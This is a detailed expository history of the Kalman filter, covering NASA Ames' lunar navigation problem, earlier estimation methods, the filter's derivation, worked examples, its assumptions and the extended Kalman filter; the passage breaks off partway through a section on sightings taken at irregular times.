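# The Rapid Engineering Uptake of the Kalman Filter and State-Space Control

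## What navigation problem did NASA face in 1959, and which methods did it have?

The Kalman filter estimates a moving system's position and speed from a series of inaccurate measurements. Rudolf Kalman, then at the Research Institute for Advanced Studies in Baltimore, published it in March 1960. Within about a year, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California were testing it for lunar navigation. *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) describes the Ames work as the first publicly known application. The filter flew to the Moon on Apollo 8 in December 1968.

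Kalman's theory came into use within a few years, although people often say that foundational theory takes decades. People who hope that theory will help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, want to know why. Some of them work on agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. One possible explanation is that NASA already had a clearly specified problem, so this section describes that problem as it stood before Kalman's paper.

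### The flight around the Moon

In April 1959 NASA Headquarters asked its field centres to staff a Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight, to plan what would follow Project Mercury, the programme to put an American in orbit. Harry Goett, an engineering manager at Ames, chaired it. According to NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959), the members first met in Washington on 25 and 26 May. They ranked nine objectives, from Mercury to a landing on Mars or Venus, but could not agree whether the long-range goal should be a satellite to survey the Moon or a landing on it. For the June meeting they asked Alfred Eggers of Ames to report on the re-entry corridor and Harris Schurmeier of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) on control, guidance and navigation. In June the committee endorsed a lunar landing. By December, according to *Chariots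 for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, most of the centres' studies assumed a more modest 14-day flight that would take two men around the Moon and back without landing.

Maxime Faget, who had helped invent the Mercury capsule and sat on the committee, later explained in *The Evolution of Flight Control of the Apollo Mission* why even this was a big step up from Mercury. Mercury needed rather crude flight control. The launch rocket's guidance put the capsule into a low orbit, three solid rockets brought it down, and the timing of their firing largely determined where in the ocean it landed. The recovery plan allowed for it to land some way off target.

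A circumlunar flight leaves far less room for error. Its path is a very long, thin Earth orbit that the Moon's gravity bends strongly. Faget recalls that even the smallest error at translunar injection, the burn that sends the craft towards the Moon, had to be corrected for the crew to get home safely. *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation* (Smith, Schmidt and McGee, 1962) reports a simulation of such errors at Ames. The reference flight passed 4,766 km above the Moon after 3.28 days. The simulated craft had a random injection error of about 1.4 km in position and 2 m/s in velocity, at a speed of roughly 11 km/s. Without correction, the predicted miss at the time of closest approach was 4,528 km, nearly as large as the planned clearance.

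The return was also hazardous, because a capsule coming back from the Moon had to fly through a very narrow corridor in the upper atmosphere. To avoid bouncing out, it would at first use negative lift, which pulls it towards the Earth. If it came in too high, it would skip back into a long orbit, and the crew might run out of supplies before the next pass. If it came in too low, the heating or deceleration would exceed what the structure could take. Goett in particular worried that the guidance and navigation technology of the day could not get a capsule into this corridor.

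The crew would therefore have to correct their path during the midcourse phase of the flight. Planners measure such corrections by the total change in speed they require, because that determines how much propellant the craft must carry. The first estimate for midcourse corrections was as high as 500 feet per second (about 150 m/s).

NASA also had to decide whether to navigate from the ground or on board the spacecraft, and its view changed. Faget says that in 1959 planners expected to navigate from the ground, using radio tracking, and to send instructions to the crew. JPL favoured ground control for its unmanned probes too. The Instrumentation Laboratory at MIT wanted the spacecraft to operate without help from the ground. Hoag (1976) recounts in *The History of Apollo On-Board Guidance, Navigation, and Control* that the laboratory had studied a Mars probe for the Air Force, with a space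 sextant and a small digital computer on board, and that its staff took the ideas to NASA in September 1959. The ideas were not used in the unmanned programme, but they suited a manned one, partly because some people feared that a hostile country might interfere with a mission run from the ground. Faget says that after planners looked more closely at orbiting and landing on the Moon, they concluded that the ground could not provide all the navigation and guidance those missions needed. Smith and colleagues likewise designed for a crew that could get home without a radio link.

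Ground tracking would still play a large role in flight. The shift to onboard navigation matters because the established methods could do the job on the ground, with large computers and plenty of time, but did not work well on board.

### A spacecraft as six numbers

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the laws of motion and any future inputs, determines how the system will evolve. A coasting spacecraft's state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. An engineer who knows all six at one moment can integrate the equations of motion to get the whole trajectory.

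The crew cannot measure the spacecraft's state directly. They can measure angles, such as the direction of the Earth against the stars or the width of the Earth's disc, but every reading carries some random error, called measurement noise. Small random disturbances, such as those from gas venting out of the spacecraft, can also affect its motion, and engineers call these process noise. Smith and colleagues treated the disturbing forces on a coasting craft as negligible and left process noise out.

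An estimate of the state is of little use without some idea of how wrong it might be. In the simplest case, a craft drifts along a straight line with no gravity. Its initial position and velocity errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 km and 1 m/s, the values that Smith and colleagues assumed along each axis at injection. After an hour, a velocity error of 1 m/s adds 3.6 km to the position error, so the uncertainty in position grows to √(1² + 3.6²), or about 3.7 km. The two errors now have a correlation of about 0.96. If the craft is ahead of where it should be, it is almost certainly going too fast, so a navigator who measures only position also learns something about velocity.

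For a spacecraft, the covariance matrix is a table with six rows and six columns. The variances (squared standard deviations) of the six errors lie along the diagonal, and the other entries measure how each pair of errors varies together.

The remaining difficulty is that neither gravity nor the angles depend on position in a straight-line way, while the convenient theory covers only straight-line relations. Engineers get round this by linearisation. They pick a reference trajectory, describe the real one by its small deviation x from the reference, and keep only the first-order terms of a Taylor series. The equations then take a simple form:

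x(t + Δt) = Φ x(t)

z(t) = H x(t) + v(t)

Here Φ is a table of numbers used to calculate the deviation at one time from the deviation at the time before, z is the deviation of the measurements from their expected values, H gives how much each measurement changes when the state changes, and v is the measurement noise. A pair of equations like this is a state-space model. This one holds only while the deviations stay small.

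H changes along the flight. For example, half the angle that the Earth's disc fills is arcsin(R₀/R), where R₀ is the Earth's radius and R is the distance from its centre. At 20,000 km, moving 1 km further away shrinks this angle by about 3.5 seconds of arc, so an instrument with an error of 20 seconds of arc measures the distance to within about 6 km. At 100,000 km, the same instrument measures it only to within about 150 km. Any good method has to account for sightings being much less precise late in the flight than early on.

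### What engineers could write down before they had a solution

With these terms, the navigation problem comes down to a fairly short list.

| Item | What engineers could write down | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | Six numbers for position and velocity | Whether to add steady instrument errors to the list |
| Dynamics | Gravity of a slightly flattened Earth, the Moon and the Sun | The finer detail of the Moon's gravity |
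| Instruments | Angles to known bodies, with random errors of a stated size | Which instrument, and how accurate |
| Permitted miss | An entry corridor with skip-out above and excess heat or load below | The shape of the capsule, and so how well it could steer |
| Fuel | A midcourse budget of up to 500 ft/s | Whether that first estimate would stand |
| Computer | Small, light, reliable, and quick enough to keep up with the sightings | The flight machine itself |

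Engineers also need a criterion for comparing estimates. Smith and colleagues chose the sum of the squared errors in the state. They admitted that its mathematical convenience was persuasive, but they also gave a physical reason. The error in a computed course correction is very nearly proportional to the error in the estimated state, so an estimate with small squared errors also wastes little fuel.

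The list looks tidy partly because Smith and colleagues finished their report in November 1961, with Kalman's paper in hand. Kalman's method requires a state, a rule for its motion, a rule for the measurements and the covariances of the errors. But some of the tidiness predates the method. The law of gravity and the geometry of the angles were centuries old, JPL was already estimating trajectories from the same kind of description, and Faget places both the corridor and the fuel budget in the discussions of 1959.

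The right-hand column is also long for a well-specified problem. In 1959 NASA hadn't settled on a mission, an instrument or a capsule. Some planners on the committee's side thought the capsule would need a lift-to-drag ratio above 1 to stay in the corridor. By 1961 designers had settled for 0.5, and the capsules that flew had only 0.35. These open choices affected the values in the problem but not its form. Smith and colleagues could run their simulation with instrument errors of 5, 20, 50 and 200 seconds of arc without changing any equations.

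### Fitting every measurement at once

The standard way to find a trajectory was batch least squares, which JPL and others already used. The engineer collects all the measurements and looks for the one trajectory that fits them best. In symbols, the task is to choose the starting state s that minimises

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is now the i-th measurement itself, hᵢ(s) is what the instrument would have read if the flight had started from s, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that instrument's error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate measurements more weight. If there is a prior estimate of the state, from the launch rocket's guidance for example, a similar term penalises straying too far from it.

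Because hᵢ is not linear, the computer has to correct its estimate repeatedly. It starts from a guess, computes the trajectory, predicts every measurement, compares the predictions with the real readings, and solves six linear equations for an improved guess. It repeats these steps until the guesses converge.

Smith and colleagues showed that this approach and Kalman's give equivalent estimates when measurement errors are independent and the assumptions are the same. The drawback of this approach is the amount of computation it requires. The computer has to store all the old measurements, because each new guess means predicting every one of them again. If the crew want an updated position after each sighting, the computer has to repeat the whole fit each time with a longer list of measurements.

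If the error in one sighting is related to the error in the next, the single σᵢ values no longer suffice, and the method must also invert a covariance matrix covering all the measurements. Twenty sightings of three angles each make a 60-by-60 matrix, and it grows with every sighting. Smith and colleagues warned that such matrices are also apt to be ill-conditioned, meaning that small rounding errors can ruin the inverse. Engineers could compute the inverses before launch and store them, but each sighting time needs a different one, so storage would again be a problem.

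This second objection is weaker than it sounds. Anderson (1963), in *Theory of Orbit Determination*, describes how JPL dealt with problems that had several thousand observations. The engineers agreed in advance to treat the errors as unrelated, or to give related measurements less weight. This removes the large inversion, though someone has to choose sensible weights. The remaining matrix is about as large as the number of unknowns, typically six by six, and even a modest computer can invert it. The case against batch fitting on board therefore rests mainly on the storage and the repeated work. The large matrix matters only where engineers insist on modelling related errors in full. Neither was a great obstacle for a ground station that didn't need an immediate answer.

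### Wiener's filter and the frequency domain

The other body of theory on hand came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT who had worked out in the 1940s how best to separate a signal from noise. His filter forms a weighted sum of past measurements, and the theory says which weights give the smallest average squared error. If h(σ) is the weight on a measurement of age σ, the best weights satisfy

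r(τ) = ∫ h(σ) c(τ − σ) dσ for every τ ≥ 0

with the integral running over all ages from zero to infinity. The function c says how strongly two measurements taken a given time apart resemble each other, and r says how strongly a measurement of a given age resembles the quantity one wants to know. This is the Wiener–Hopf equation. The unknown h sits inside the integral, so the engineer has to solve for a whole function at once, usually by breaking the signals down into their frequencies.

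The approach works well when the signals are stationary, meaning their statistical properties stay the same over time. The weight on a measurement then depends only on its age, so an engineer can solve the equation once and build a fixed filter. Radar signals and the hum on a telephone line can be close enough to stationary for this to work.

On a flight to the Moon, the statistics of the signals change with time. A position error of about a kilometre at injection can grow to thousands of kilometres near the Moon, and a sighting becomes less useful as the Earth recedes. The measurements also start at a definite moment instead of stretching back indefinitely. The Wiener-Hopf equation can be adapted to such signals, but the weights then depend on the present time as well as on the age of the measurement. The navigator would need a new solution for every estimate, each involving six linked quantities,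 which was impractical for a small spacecraft computer.

Control engineers of the period also worked mostly in terms of frequency. A feedback controller compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing and acts on the difference, as an autopilot does when it holds an aircraft's nose level. Designers described the loop by its transfer function, which gives the size and delay of the response to an oscillation at each frequency. An aircraft follows a slow oscillation of its controls closely but lags behind a fast one. If the total lag around the loop reaches half a cycle, the controller's correction pushes the wrong way, and if the loop still amplifies at that frequency, the oscillation grows. Designers therefore plotted the response and adjusted the controller until both the lag and the amplification were within a safe margin. They could often do this from measured responses, without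 a detailed model of the machine, and the margin gave some protection when the machine differed from what they expected. The method worked well for a loop with one input, one output and constant properties, but it was little help in estimating six linked numbers along a path where the properties changed by the hour.

### The simpler schemes Ames compared

Smith and colleagues do not describe what Ames tried before it had Kalman's paper. They compare the filter with two simpler schemes, and although they did so afterwards, the figures give a fair idea of what an on-board navigator could have expected without the filter.

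The first method was to smooth the angles. The navigator takes many readings, fits a simple curve to each angle over time, and works out the position from the smoothed values. Smith and colleagues calculated that, for an instrument with an error of 20 seconds of arc, smoothing would need 156 observations to match the position accuracy that the filter reached with 20. With an error of 200 seconds of arc, it would need about 1,300. They thought the gap arose largely because smoothing does not use what engineers know about the likely injection errors. The real figure may well be higher, because the calculation assumes that the errors in the readings are independent. Fitting 156 observations into the two hours of simulated sightings means taking one about every 46 seconds, and errors that close together are less likely to be independent.

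An even simpler option was to take two sightings, each of three angles. Three angles are enough to fix a position, and two positions a known time apart give a velocity. A longer gap between sightings improves the velocity estimate until the growing error in the second position outweighs the benefit; the best gap in the simulated flight was about 50 minutes. With an instrument error of 20 seconds of arc, the errors were about five times the filter's towards the end of the simulated period, and almost as large as the deviation the navigator should have expected before taking any sightings. The method's one real advantage was that the calculations were easy enough to do without a digital computer, and Smith and colleagues thought it worth considering as a standby for parts of the flight if the computer failed.

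## How does the Kalman filter work, and what does it assume?

Kalman's filter, introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960), stores only the current estimate and its covariance matrix, and updates both with a few equations whenever a measurement arrives. It doesn't need to store past observations, as batch fitting did, or calculate a new set of weights for every estimate, as Wiener's method did.

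According to Kalman and Bucy (1961), in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory*, the method combined two ideas that mathematicians already knew well. It described a system by its state and a rule for moving from each state to the next, and it treated the best linear estimate as a geometric projection. Richard Bucy, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, had independently reached much the same result, building on earlier work by Follin and Hanson. Both men had concluded that it was easier to find an equation for how the error covariance changes with time, and get the weights from that, than to solve the Wiener–Hopf equation directly.

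### The model

The filter needs a state-space model with noise in both equations:

x(k + 1) = F x(k) + w(k)

z(k) = H x(k) + v(k)

k counts the time steps, and F is the table written as Φ in the earlier spacecraft equations. The process noise w has covariance Q, and the measurement noise v has covariance R. Both noises average zero, and neither is correlated with its own values at other steps, with the other noise, or with the error in the starting estimate. Kalman's 1960 equations had no separate v, and he treated measurement error as an extra part of the state. Engineers now use the version with separate Q and R.

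An engineer can usually get F from the laws of motion, H from geometry and R from tests of the instrument. Q takes more judgement, because it describes disturbances that nobody has modelled in detail. In *A Guided Tour of Kalman Filtering*, a US Naval Weapons Center tutorial, Hampton (1975) shows how to choose Q for a radar that tracks an aircraft twice a second. The aircraft flies at nominally constant speed, but gusts and uneven thrust give it random accelerations of about 2 m/s². Over half a second, an acceleration a changes the speed by a/2 and the position by a/8. Q therefore contains variances of 1/16 m² for position and 1 m²/s² for velocity, and a covariance of 1/4 m²/s between them.

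Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, which violates the assumption that v is uncorrelated over time. Engineers usually handle this by enlarging the state. If a sextant always reads slightly high, the engineer adds the offset as a seventh unknown, with a row in F that keeps it constant. The remaining error is then closer to the uncorrelated noise the theory requires.

### Predicting the next state

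Suppose the navigator has just used a measurement and holds an estimate x̂⁺ with covariance P⁺. The plus sign marks values that include the latest measurement. To predict the next state, the filter applies the law of motion and sets the unknown disturbance to its average, zero:

x̂ = F x̂⁺

If e is the error in the old estimate, the error in the prediction is F e + w. The covariance matrix is the average of an error multiplied by its own transpose, which a prime denotes here. Multiplying out (F e + w)(F e + w)' and averaging gives

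P = F P⁺ F' + Q

The cross terms are zero because the new disturbance is uncorrelated with the old error. The term F P⁺ F' describes how the motion reshapes the existing uncertainty, as with the drifting craft described earlier. Q adds the uncertainty that arose during the step.

### Correcting it with a measurement

When a measurement z arrives, the filter compares it with H x̂, the reading that the prediction implies. The difference is the innovation. The filter multiplies it by the gain K and adds the result to the prediction:

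x̂⁺ = x̂ + K (z − H x̂)

The equation above has this form because the error must average zero, a requirement Podesta (1994) uses in his derivation in *Brief Tutorial on the Kalman Filter*. A linear combination of the prediction and the measurement, A x̂ + K z, has an error that averages zero for every possible state only if A = I − K H, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the equation above and leaves only K to choose.

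With e now standing for the error in the prediction, the error after the correction is (I − K H) e − K v. Its covariance is

P⁺ = (I − K H) P (I − K H)' + K R K'

A larger gain removes more of the prediction's error but lets in more of the instrument's. Hampton finds the best compromise by minimising the sum of the variances on the diagonal of P⁺. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

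−2 (I − K H) P H' + 2 K R = 0

and therefore

K = P H' (H P H' + R)⁻¹

With this gain, the covariance simplifies to

P⁺ = (I − K H) P

The innovation has an expected variance of H P H' + R, where H P H' comes from uncertainty in the state and R from noise in the instrument. P H' is the covariance between the errors in the state and the error in the predicted reading. The gain is this covariance divided by the innovation's variance, like the slope of a regression line.

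The only matrix the filter has to invert has one row and one column for each reading taken at one time. For three angles, it is three by three, however long the flight has lasted. If the errors in the angles are uncorrelated, the computer can process the angles one at a time, and each inversion becomes an ordinary division.

### A worked example

Take a single quantity that should stay constant, so F and H are both 1. The starting estimate is 10, with a variance of 4. An instrument with a variance of 1 then reads 13.

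The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The innovation is 3, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4, and its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. The new estimate is closer to the measurement because the measurement was more precise than the starting estimate.

Before the next reading, process noise with a variance of 0.2 acts on the quantity. The prediction remains 12.4, but its variance rises to 1. The instrument then reads 12, again with a variance of 1. The prediction and the reading are equally precise, so the gain is 0.5 and the new estimate is halfway between them.

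| Stage | Gain | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 4 |
| After the reading of 13 | 0.8 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| After process noise | – | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| After the reading of 12 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 |

The final estimate weights the reading of 12 at 50%, the reading of 13 at 40% and the original value of 10 at 10%. With Wiener's method, an engineer would have had to solve for these weights directly. The Kalman filter produces them through repeated updates, which also adjust the weights if the instrument or the process noise changes.

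With more readings, the gain settles at about 0.36, where each measurement removes as much variance as the process noise has added since the previous one. Without process noise, the gain would keep falling towards zero, because the filter would model the quantity as a constant and each reading would make the estimate more precise.

When the state contains several numbers, measuring one can improve the estimates of the others. Suppose the navigator of the drifting craft measures its position after an hour, with a standard deviation of 1 km, but cannot measure its velocity. If the measurement is 2 km ahead of the prediction, the filter moves the position estimate forward by 1.87 km. It also raises the velocity estimate by 0.48 m/s, because the errors in the predicted position and velocity are correlated. The standard deviation of the velocity falls from 1 m/s to 0.37 m/s. Hampton considers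 the filter's most important property to be its ability to reconstruct the whole state from partial measurements.

### Why the old measurements can go

An ordinary average shows the principle. When a new reading follows n − 1 earlier ones, moving the old mean by 1/n of the difference between the new reading and the old mean gives the updated mean, without needing the earlier readings. Hampton points out that this is itself a Kalman filter, for a constant with no process noise and no useful starting estimate.

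For the general case, Kalman used the geometry of projection. He treated each random quantity as an arrow whose squared length is its average squared value, with uncorrelated quantities perpendicular to each other. The best linear estimate of the state is then the linear combination of the measurements closest to the state. The remaining error is perpendicular to every measurement, because if it were still correlated with one, adding a small multiple of that measurement to the estimate would reduce the error further.

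The innovation is the part of a new measurement that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The filter can therefore project the state onto the innovation alone and add the result to its existing estimate. The derivation above found only the best gain for a filter of a given form. The projection argument shows that no other linear combination of the measurements would do better, even if the computer had stored every reading.

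A spacecraft computer thus has to carry forward six numbers for the estimate and 21 for the covariance, since 15 of the 36 entries in the symmetric covariance matrix are duplicates. The total is the same after 20 sightings or 2,000. These numbers fully replace the old sightings only when the model is linear. Batch least squares keeps the old sightings, so in a nonlinear problem it can recalculate their effect around a better trajectory, which a filter that has discarded them cannot do.

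### Calculating the accuracy before the flight

The measurement z appears in the equation for the estimate, but not in the equations for P, P⁺ or K. Podesta notes that engineers can therefore calculate every variance and gain before taking any measurements. In the worked example, the variances of 0.8 and 0.5 depend on the precision of the instrument and the size of the process noise, and would have been the same for any two readings.

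This makes the filter a planning tool as well as a navigation method. An engineer can choose a flight path, an instrument and a timetable of sightings, then use the covariance equations to calculate the expected navigation error at each point. If the instrument in the example had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the final variance would be about 1.42 instead of 0.5, and the engineer would know this before buying the instrument. The engineer can also compare two timetables this way, or find which sighting would reduce the largest remaining uncertainty. On a nonlinear flight, F and H depend on the trajectory, so these figures hold only while the craft stays near the planned path.

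Hampton's radar example shows how the gains change with the quality of the data. He alternated between lower and higher noise for the first ten readings, then held the noise constant. The gains rose for the better readings and fell for the worse ones, then settled to constant values after the noise became constant. The filter calculated these changes from the stated values of R, without any adjustment by hand.

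The computed covariance gives the accuracy that the filter would have if the model were right, and the readings do not affect it. If the instrument in the example had read 130 instead of 13, the estimate would have jumped to 106, but the computed variance would still have been 0.8. To detect a faulty reading or a wrong model, an engineer has to compare the innovations with their expected variance, H P H' + R.

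### The continuous version

Kalman and Bucy worked out the same method for signals that arrive continuously, as they do in analogue electronics. The law of motion becomes a differential equation, dx/dt = F x + w, and the covariance satisfies

dP/dt = F P + P F' + Q − P H' R⁻¹ H P

with the gain K = P H' R⁻¹. The terms with F describe the effect of the motion on the uncertainty, Q adds to it, and the last term is the reduction that the measurements bring. This is a Riccati equation, a type that mathematicians already knew from the calculus of variations. The same kind of equation gives the gains of an optimal controller. R must be invertible, which means that no part of the signal is free of noise.

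For a stationary problem, the covariance eventually stops changing, so setting dP/dt to zero gives Wiener's filter by ordinary algebra. In the worked example without the starting transient, the equation reduces to 0.2 − P² = 0, so P is about 0.45. The step-by-step filter gives 0.56 just before each reading and 0.36 just after. Kalman and Bucy also solved a harder case, in which instruments measure both the position and velocity of an object that moves at random. The conventional method would have required factorising a two-by-two matrix of frequency spectra, which they considered much more difficult.

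Kalman and Bucy complained that many published solutions to Wiener's problem were "unusable for practical computation" once the system became even moderately large. They called it old-fashioned to regard a problem as solved once someone had written down its answer as a formula. Their covariance equation was a procedure that a computer could carry out, and they considered the computational problem solved "except for purely numerical difficulties". Engineers with small flight computers still had to deal with those difficulties, but they could start from a theory much closer to a program than the Wiener–Hopf equation was.

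### What "optimal" means

The filter is optimal only under stated conditions, and different conditions support different claims.

| What the engineer knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| F, H, Q, R and the starting mean and covariance, with noise as described above | The smallest mean squared error of any linear estimator |
| All of this, and that the starting state and the noise are jointly Gaussian | The smallest mean squared error of any estimator, linear or not |
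| F, H and the starting mean, but only upper limits for the covariances | An estimate that may not be optimal, with a computed covariance that does not understate the error |

A linear estimator is a sum of the measurements with fixed weights, plus perhaps a constant. Kalman and Bucy prove that, among linear estimators, the filter minimises the error in every linear combination of the state at once. The choice of units therefore makes no difference to the estimate under the criterion that Smith and colleagues used, the sum of the squared errors in position and velocity. The sum itself depends on the units, because it adds square kilometres to squares of metres per second, but the same filter minimises the position error, the velocity error and any weighted sum of their squares.

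The third row matters because nobody knows the covariance of an instrument's error exactly. Suppose the first instrument in the worked example really has a variance of 0.5, but a cautious engineer enters 1. The filter uses a gain of 0.8 and reports a variance of 0.8. The true variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.44 the filter would have reached if the engineer had entered 0.5. The estimate is still more accurate than the filter reports. Understating the noise, or getting the law of motion wrong, is more dangerous, because the true error can then exceed the reported one.

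### Does the noise have to be Gaussian?

Many writers say that the Kalman filter requires Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose values follow a bell-shaped curve. *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter* (Uhlmann and Julier, 2022) quotes a dozen works that say so or could give readers that impression. According to one, the filter cannot be used at all when the measurements have some other distribution. Uhlmann and Julier complain that engineers reject the filter for this reason and turn to more complicated methods.

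The Kalman filter does not assume a distribution of any particular shape, because the derivation above uses only averages, variances and covariances. Podesta likewise says that the engineer needs only the mean and variance of the starting state.

Uhlmann and Julier trace the mistaken belief that the Kalman filter requires Gaussian distributions to a second derivation, which Ho and Lee published in 1964. It starts from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and tracks the whole probability distribution of the state. If all the distributions are Gaussian, a mean and a covariance describe each one completely, and the result is Kalman's equations. Textbooks often teach this version, and readers easily mistake an assumption of the proof for a requirement of the filter. Hampton derives the same equations both ways, first from squared errors with no assumption about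 the shape of the distributions, and then from Gaussian distributions by maximum likelihood.

If the noise is Gaussian, the estimate and covariance define the full probability distribution of the state, so a navigator can calculate the chance that the craft is within 1 km of its estimated position. Without that assumption, the covariance gives the size of the typical error but not exact probabilities. Kalman and Bucy add that under Gaussian noise the same estimate is also best for many ways of penalising errors besides the squared error.

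Without Gaussian assumptions, the Kalman filter is guaranteed to have the smallest mean squared error only among linear estimators. Uhlmann and Julier therefore go too far when they write that it has the smallest mean squared error "without any assumptions of Gaussianity". Suppose a quantity is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the measurement noise is spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9. The Kalman filter, which is the best linear estimator here, starts with a variance of 1, uses a gain of 0.79, and still has a variance of 0.21 after the reading. A nonlinear rule that uses only the sign of the reading makes no errors, because a positive reading can come only from +1 and a negative one only from −1.

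Hampton claims that the Kalman filter is the best of all filters, linear or nonlinear, when only means and covariances are known. This is true in the worst case. The filter's mean squared error is the same for every distribution with the given covariances, including the Gaussian, for which no other method can do better. A nonlinear rule may have a smaller error for some distributions, but not for all of them, and the engineer has to know the shape of the noise to use it.

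### What no filter can recover

Even a perfect model does not help if the measurements contain no information about part of the state. A system is observable if a finite run of noise-free measurements would determine the whole state.

When F and H are constant and there are no disturbances, a starting state x produces the readings H x, H F x, H F² x and so on, each of which gives an equation for the unknown x. If the state has n numbers, the engineer stacks H, H F, up to H Fⁿ⁻¹, and checks whether the stack has rank n, meaning n independent equations. Later readings add no new independent equations, because higher powers of F are linear combinations of the lower ones.

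In the earlier example of a craft on a straight line, the state is position and velocity, and T is the time between readings. If the navigator measures position, H is [1 0] and H F is [1 T]. These two rows are independent, so the system is observable.

If the navigator measures only velocity, H is [0 1] and H F is also [0 1], so the second reading repeats the first equation and the rank is 1. Two craft 100 km apart with the same velocity would always produce the same readings, so no filter could tell them apart. The navigator can calculate how far the craft has moved since the start, but any error in the assumed starting position remains.

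A steady instrument error can go undetected in the same way. Suppose an instrument measures a fixed quantity but adds a constant offset. The readings reveal only the sum of the two. If the quantity has a starting variance of 4 and the offset has a variance of 1, no number of readings can reduce the variance of the quantity below 0.8. To reduce it further, the engineer needs a second kind of instrument, or a manoeuvre that changes the quantity by a known factor without changing the offset.

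Along a flight path, F and H change with time, so the simple rank test no longer applies. Kalman and Bucy instead use a matrix that adds up the information about the state from all the measurements over an interval. This is the statistician R. A. Fisher's information matrix, calculated for a system without process noise. If the matrix is invertible, the system is observable over that interval. If not, the measurements cannot determine at least one combination of the unknowns. Like the rank test, this test gives only a yes or no, so engineers use the predicted covariance to distinguish a good set of sightings from a barely adequate one.

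Observability also helps keep a filter stable, meaning that the effects of old errors die away. Kalman and Bucy warn that an optimal filter need not be stable. They prove stability when the information from the measurements stays above a fixed minimum, the process noise affects every part of the state by at least a similar minimum, and the model's coefficients and noise covariances stay within fixed limits. The filter's error covariance then also converges to the same values from any starting values, and rounding errors in its calculation tend to fade.

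One of Kalman and Bucy's examples is observable but fails the conditions of the stability theorem. A particle leaves a known point at an unknown constant velocity, with no process noise, and an instrument tracks its position continuously. As time t passes, the gain on position falls roughly as 3/t and the computed variances shrink to zero, so later readings have almost no effect on the estimate. Kalman and Bucy show that this filter is optimal for its model but not stable. Smith and colleagues also left process noise out of their model of the lunar flight, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions either.

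## How did the 1960 paper become a spacecraft navigation method?

Stanley Schmidt headed the Dynamic Analysis Branch at Ames, which was working on navigation to the Moon when Kalman's paper came out. His son Greg told NASA that Schmidt remembered it as a very difficult problem, and that "they didn't have a mathematical solution to it". That is slightly overstated, since JPL's batch fit was a mathematical solution, but Ames did lack one that a small onboard computer could run after every sighting.

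Kalman came to Ames in 1960, according to the biographical article *Rudolf E. Kálmán*. Accounts differ on whether Schmidt invited him or Kalman proposed the visit himself. According to an obituary of Schmidt on SpaceRef, other electrical engineers had rejected Kalman's work, but Schmidt realised as he read the paper that he could use the method for Apollo's navigation. The obituary dates his team's first practical application to the following summer.

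Kalman's proof used projections in an abstract space, which may have put some engineers off. When Smith and colleagues wrote up the Ames work in November 1961, they took the proof as given and tried to describe the application in a way that system designers could readily follow. They spent much more space on what a computer had to do at each sighting.

The Ames report describes its approach as "a specialization" of concepts Kalman had proposed. Greg Schmidt, in I-Connect007's *Math Invented for Moon Landing Helps Your Flight Arrive on Time*, calls his father's treatment of the nonlinear problem "a major extension of Kalman's work". The first description is more accurate mathematically, because the report contains no new theorem about how well a filter can perform. But Kalman's equations applied only to linear systems, and a flight to the Moon is nonlinear, so someone had to decide where in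 the calculation to use linear approximations and where to avoid them.

### A linear filter on a curved path

The direct way to apply Kalman's equations is to linearise everything around the planned trajectory. Engineers can then calculate Φ and H before launch and store them in the computer.

This works while the craft stays close to its planned path. Suppose it is meant to be 100,000 km from the Earth's centre but is really 5,000 km further out, perhaps because the crew have abandoned the mission and are heading home early. The straight-line rule's prediction for half the angle across the Earth's disc is then wrong by about 31 seconds of arc, which is more than the random error of an instrument accurate to 20 seconds of arc.

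Smith and colleagues pointed out that the part of the filter that carries the estimate does not have to be linear. The computer can hold the actual position and velocity, integrate the full equations of gravity to find where the craft should be at the next sighting, and work out the expected angles from exact geometry. The correction then becomes

x̂⁺ = x̂ + K (z − h(x̂))

where x̂ is the predicted position and velocity, and h(x̂) is the set of angles that the crew would read from there.

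The covariance still requires linear equations, because the rule P = Φ P⁺ Φ' holds only for a linear system. The covariance describes the difference between the estimate and the truth, and the estimate is usually closer to the truth than the planned path is, so Smith and colleagues calculated Φ and H around the current estimate. If the estimate in the example above is wrong by 50 km, the straight-line rule produces an angle error of only about 0.003 seconds of arc, even though the craft is 5,000 km off its planned path.

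Engineers now call this the extended Kalman filter. Some of what Kalman had proved no longer holds for it. The covariance is only approximate, and nobody can calculate the exact gains before the flight, because Φ and H depend on the estimate and therefore on the readings. Smith and colleagues expected the method to work even after very large departures from the plan, such as an aborted mission, "as long as the estimate itself was always reasonably good".

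The change also gives the onboard computer more to do. To find Φ, it integrates six copies of the linearised equations of motion alongside the main trajectory. Each copy starts at the last sighting with an error of one unit in one of the six numbers and no error in the others. The fourth copy, for example, starts with an error of 1 m/s in the first component of velocity, and the resulting errors in all six numbers at the next sighting form the fourth column of Φ.

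Schmidt's nonlinear adaptation required more onboard calculation at this step than storing the matrix Φ in advance would have, although the SpaceRef obituary says the adaptation reduced the problem's computational complexity. Smith and colleagues accepted the extra work partly because stored matrices would be awkward to use if the crew took sightings at arbitrary times.

### Sightings at irregular times

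In the form that Smith and colleagues took from Kalman, a single equation carries the covariance from one sighting to the next. Without process noise, it is

P(k + 1) = Φ [P(k) − K H P(k)] Φ'

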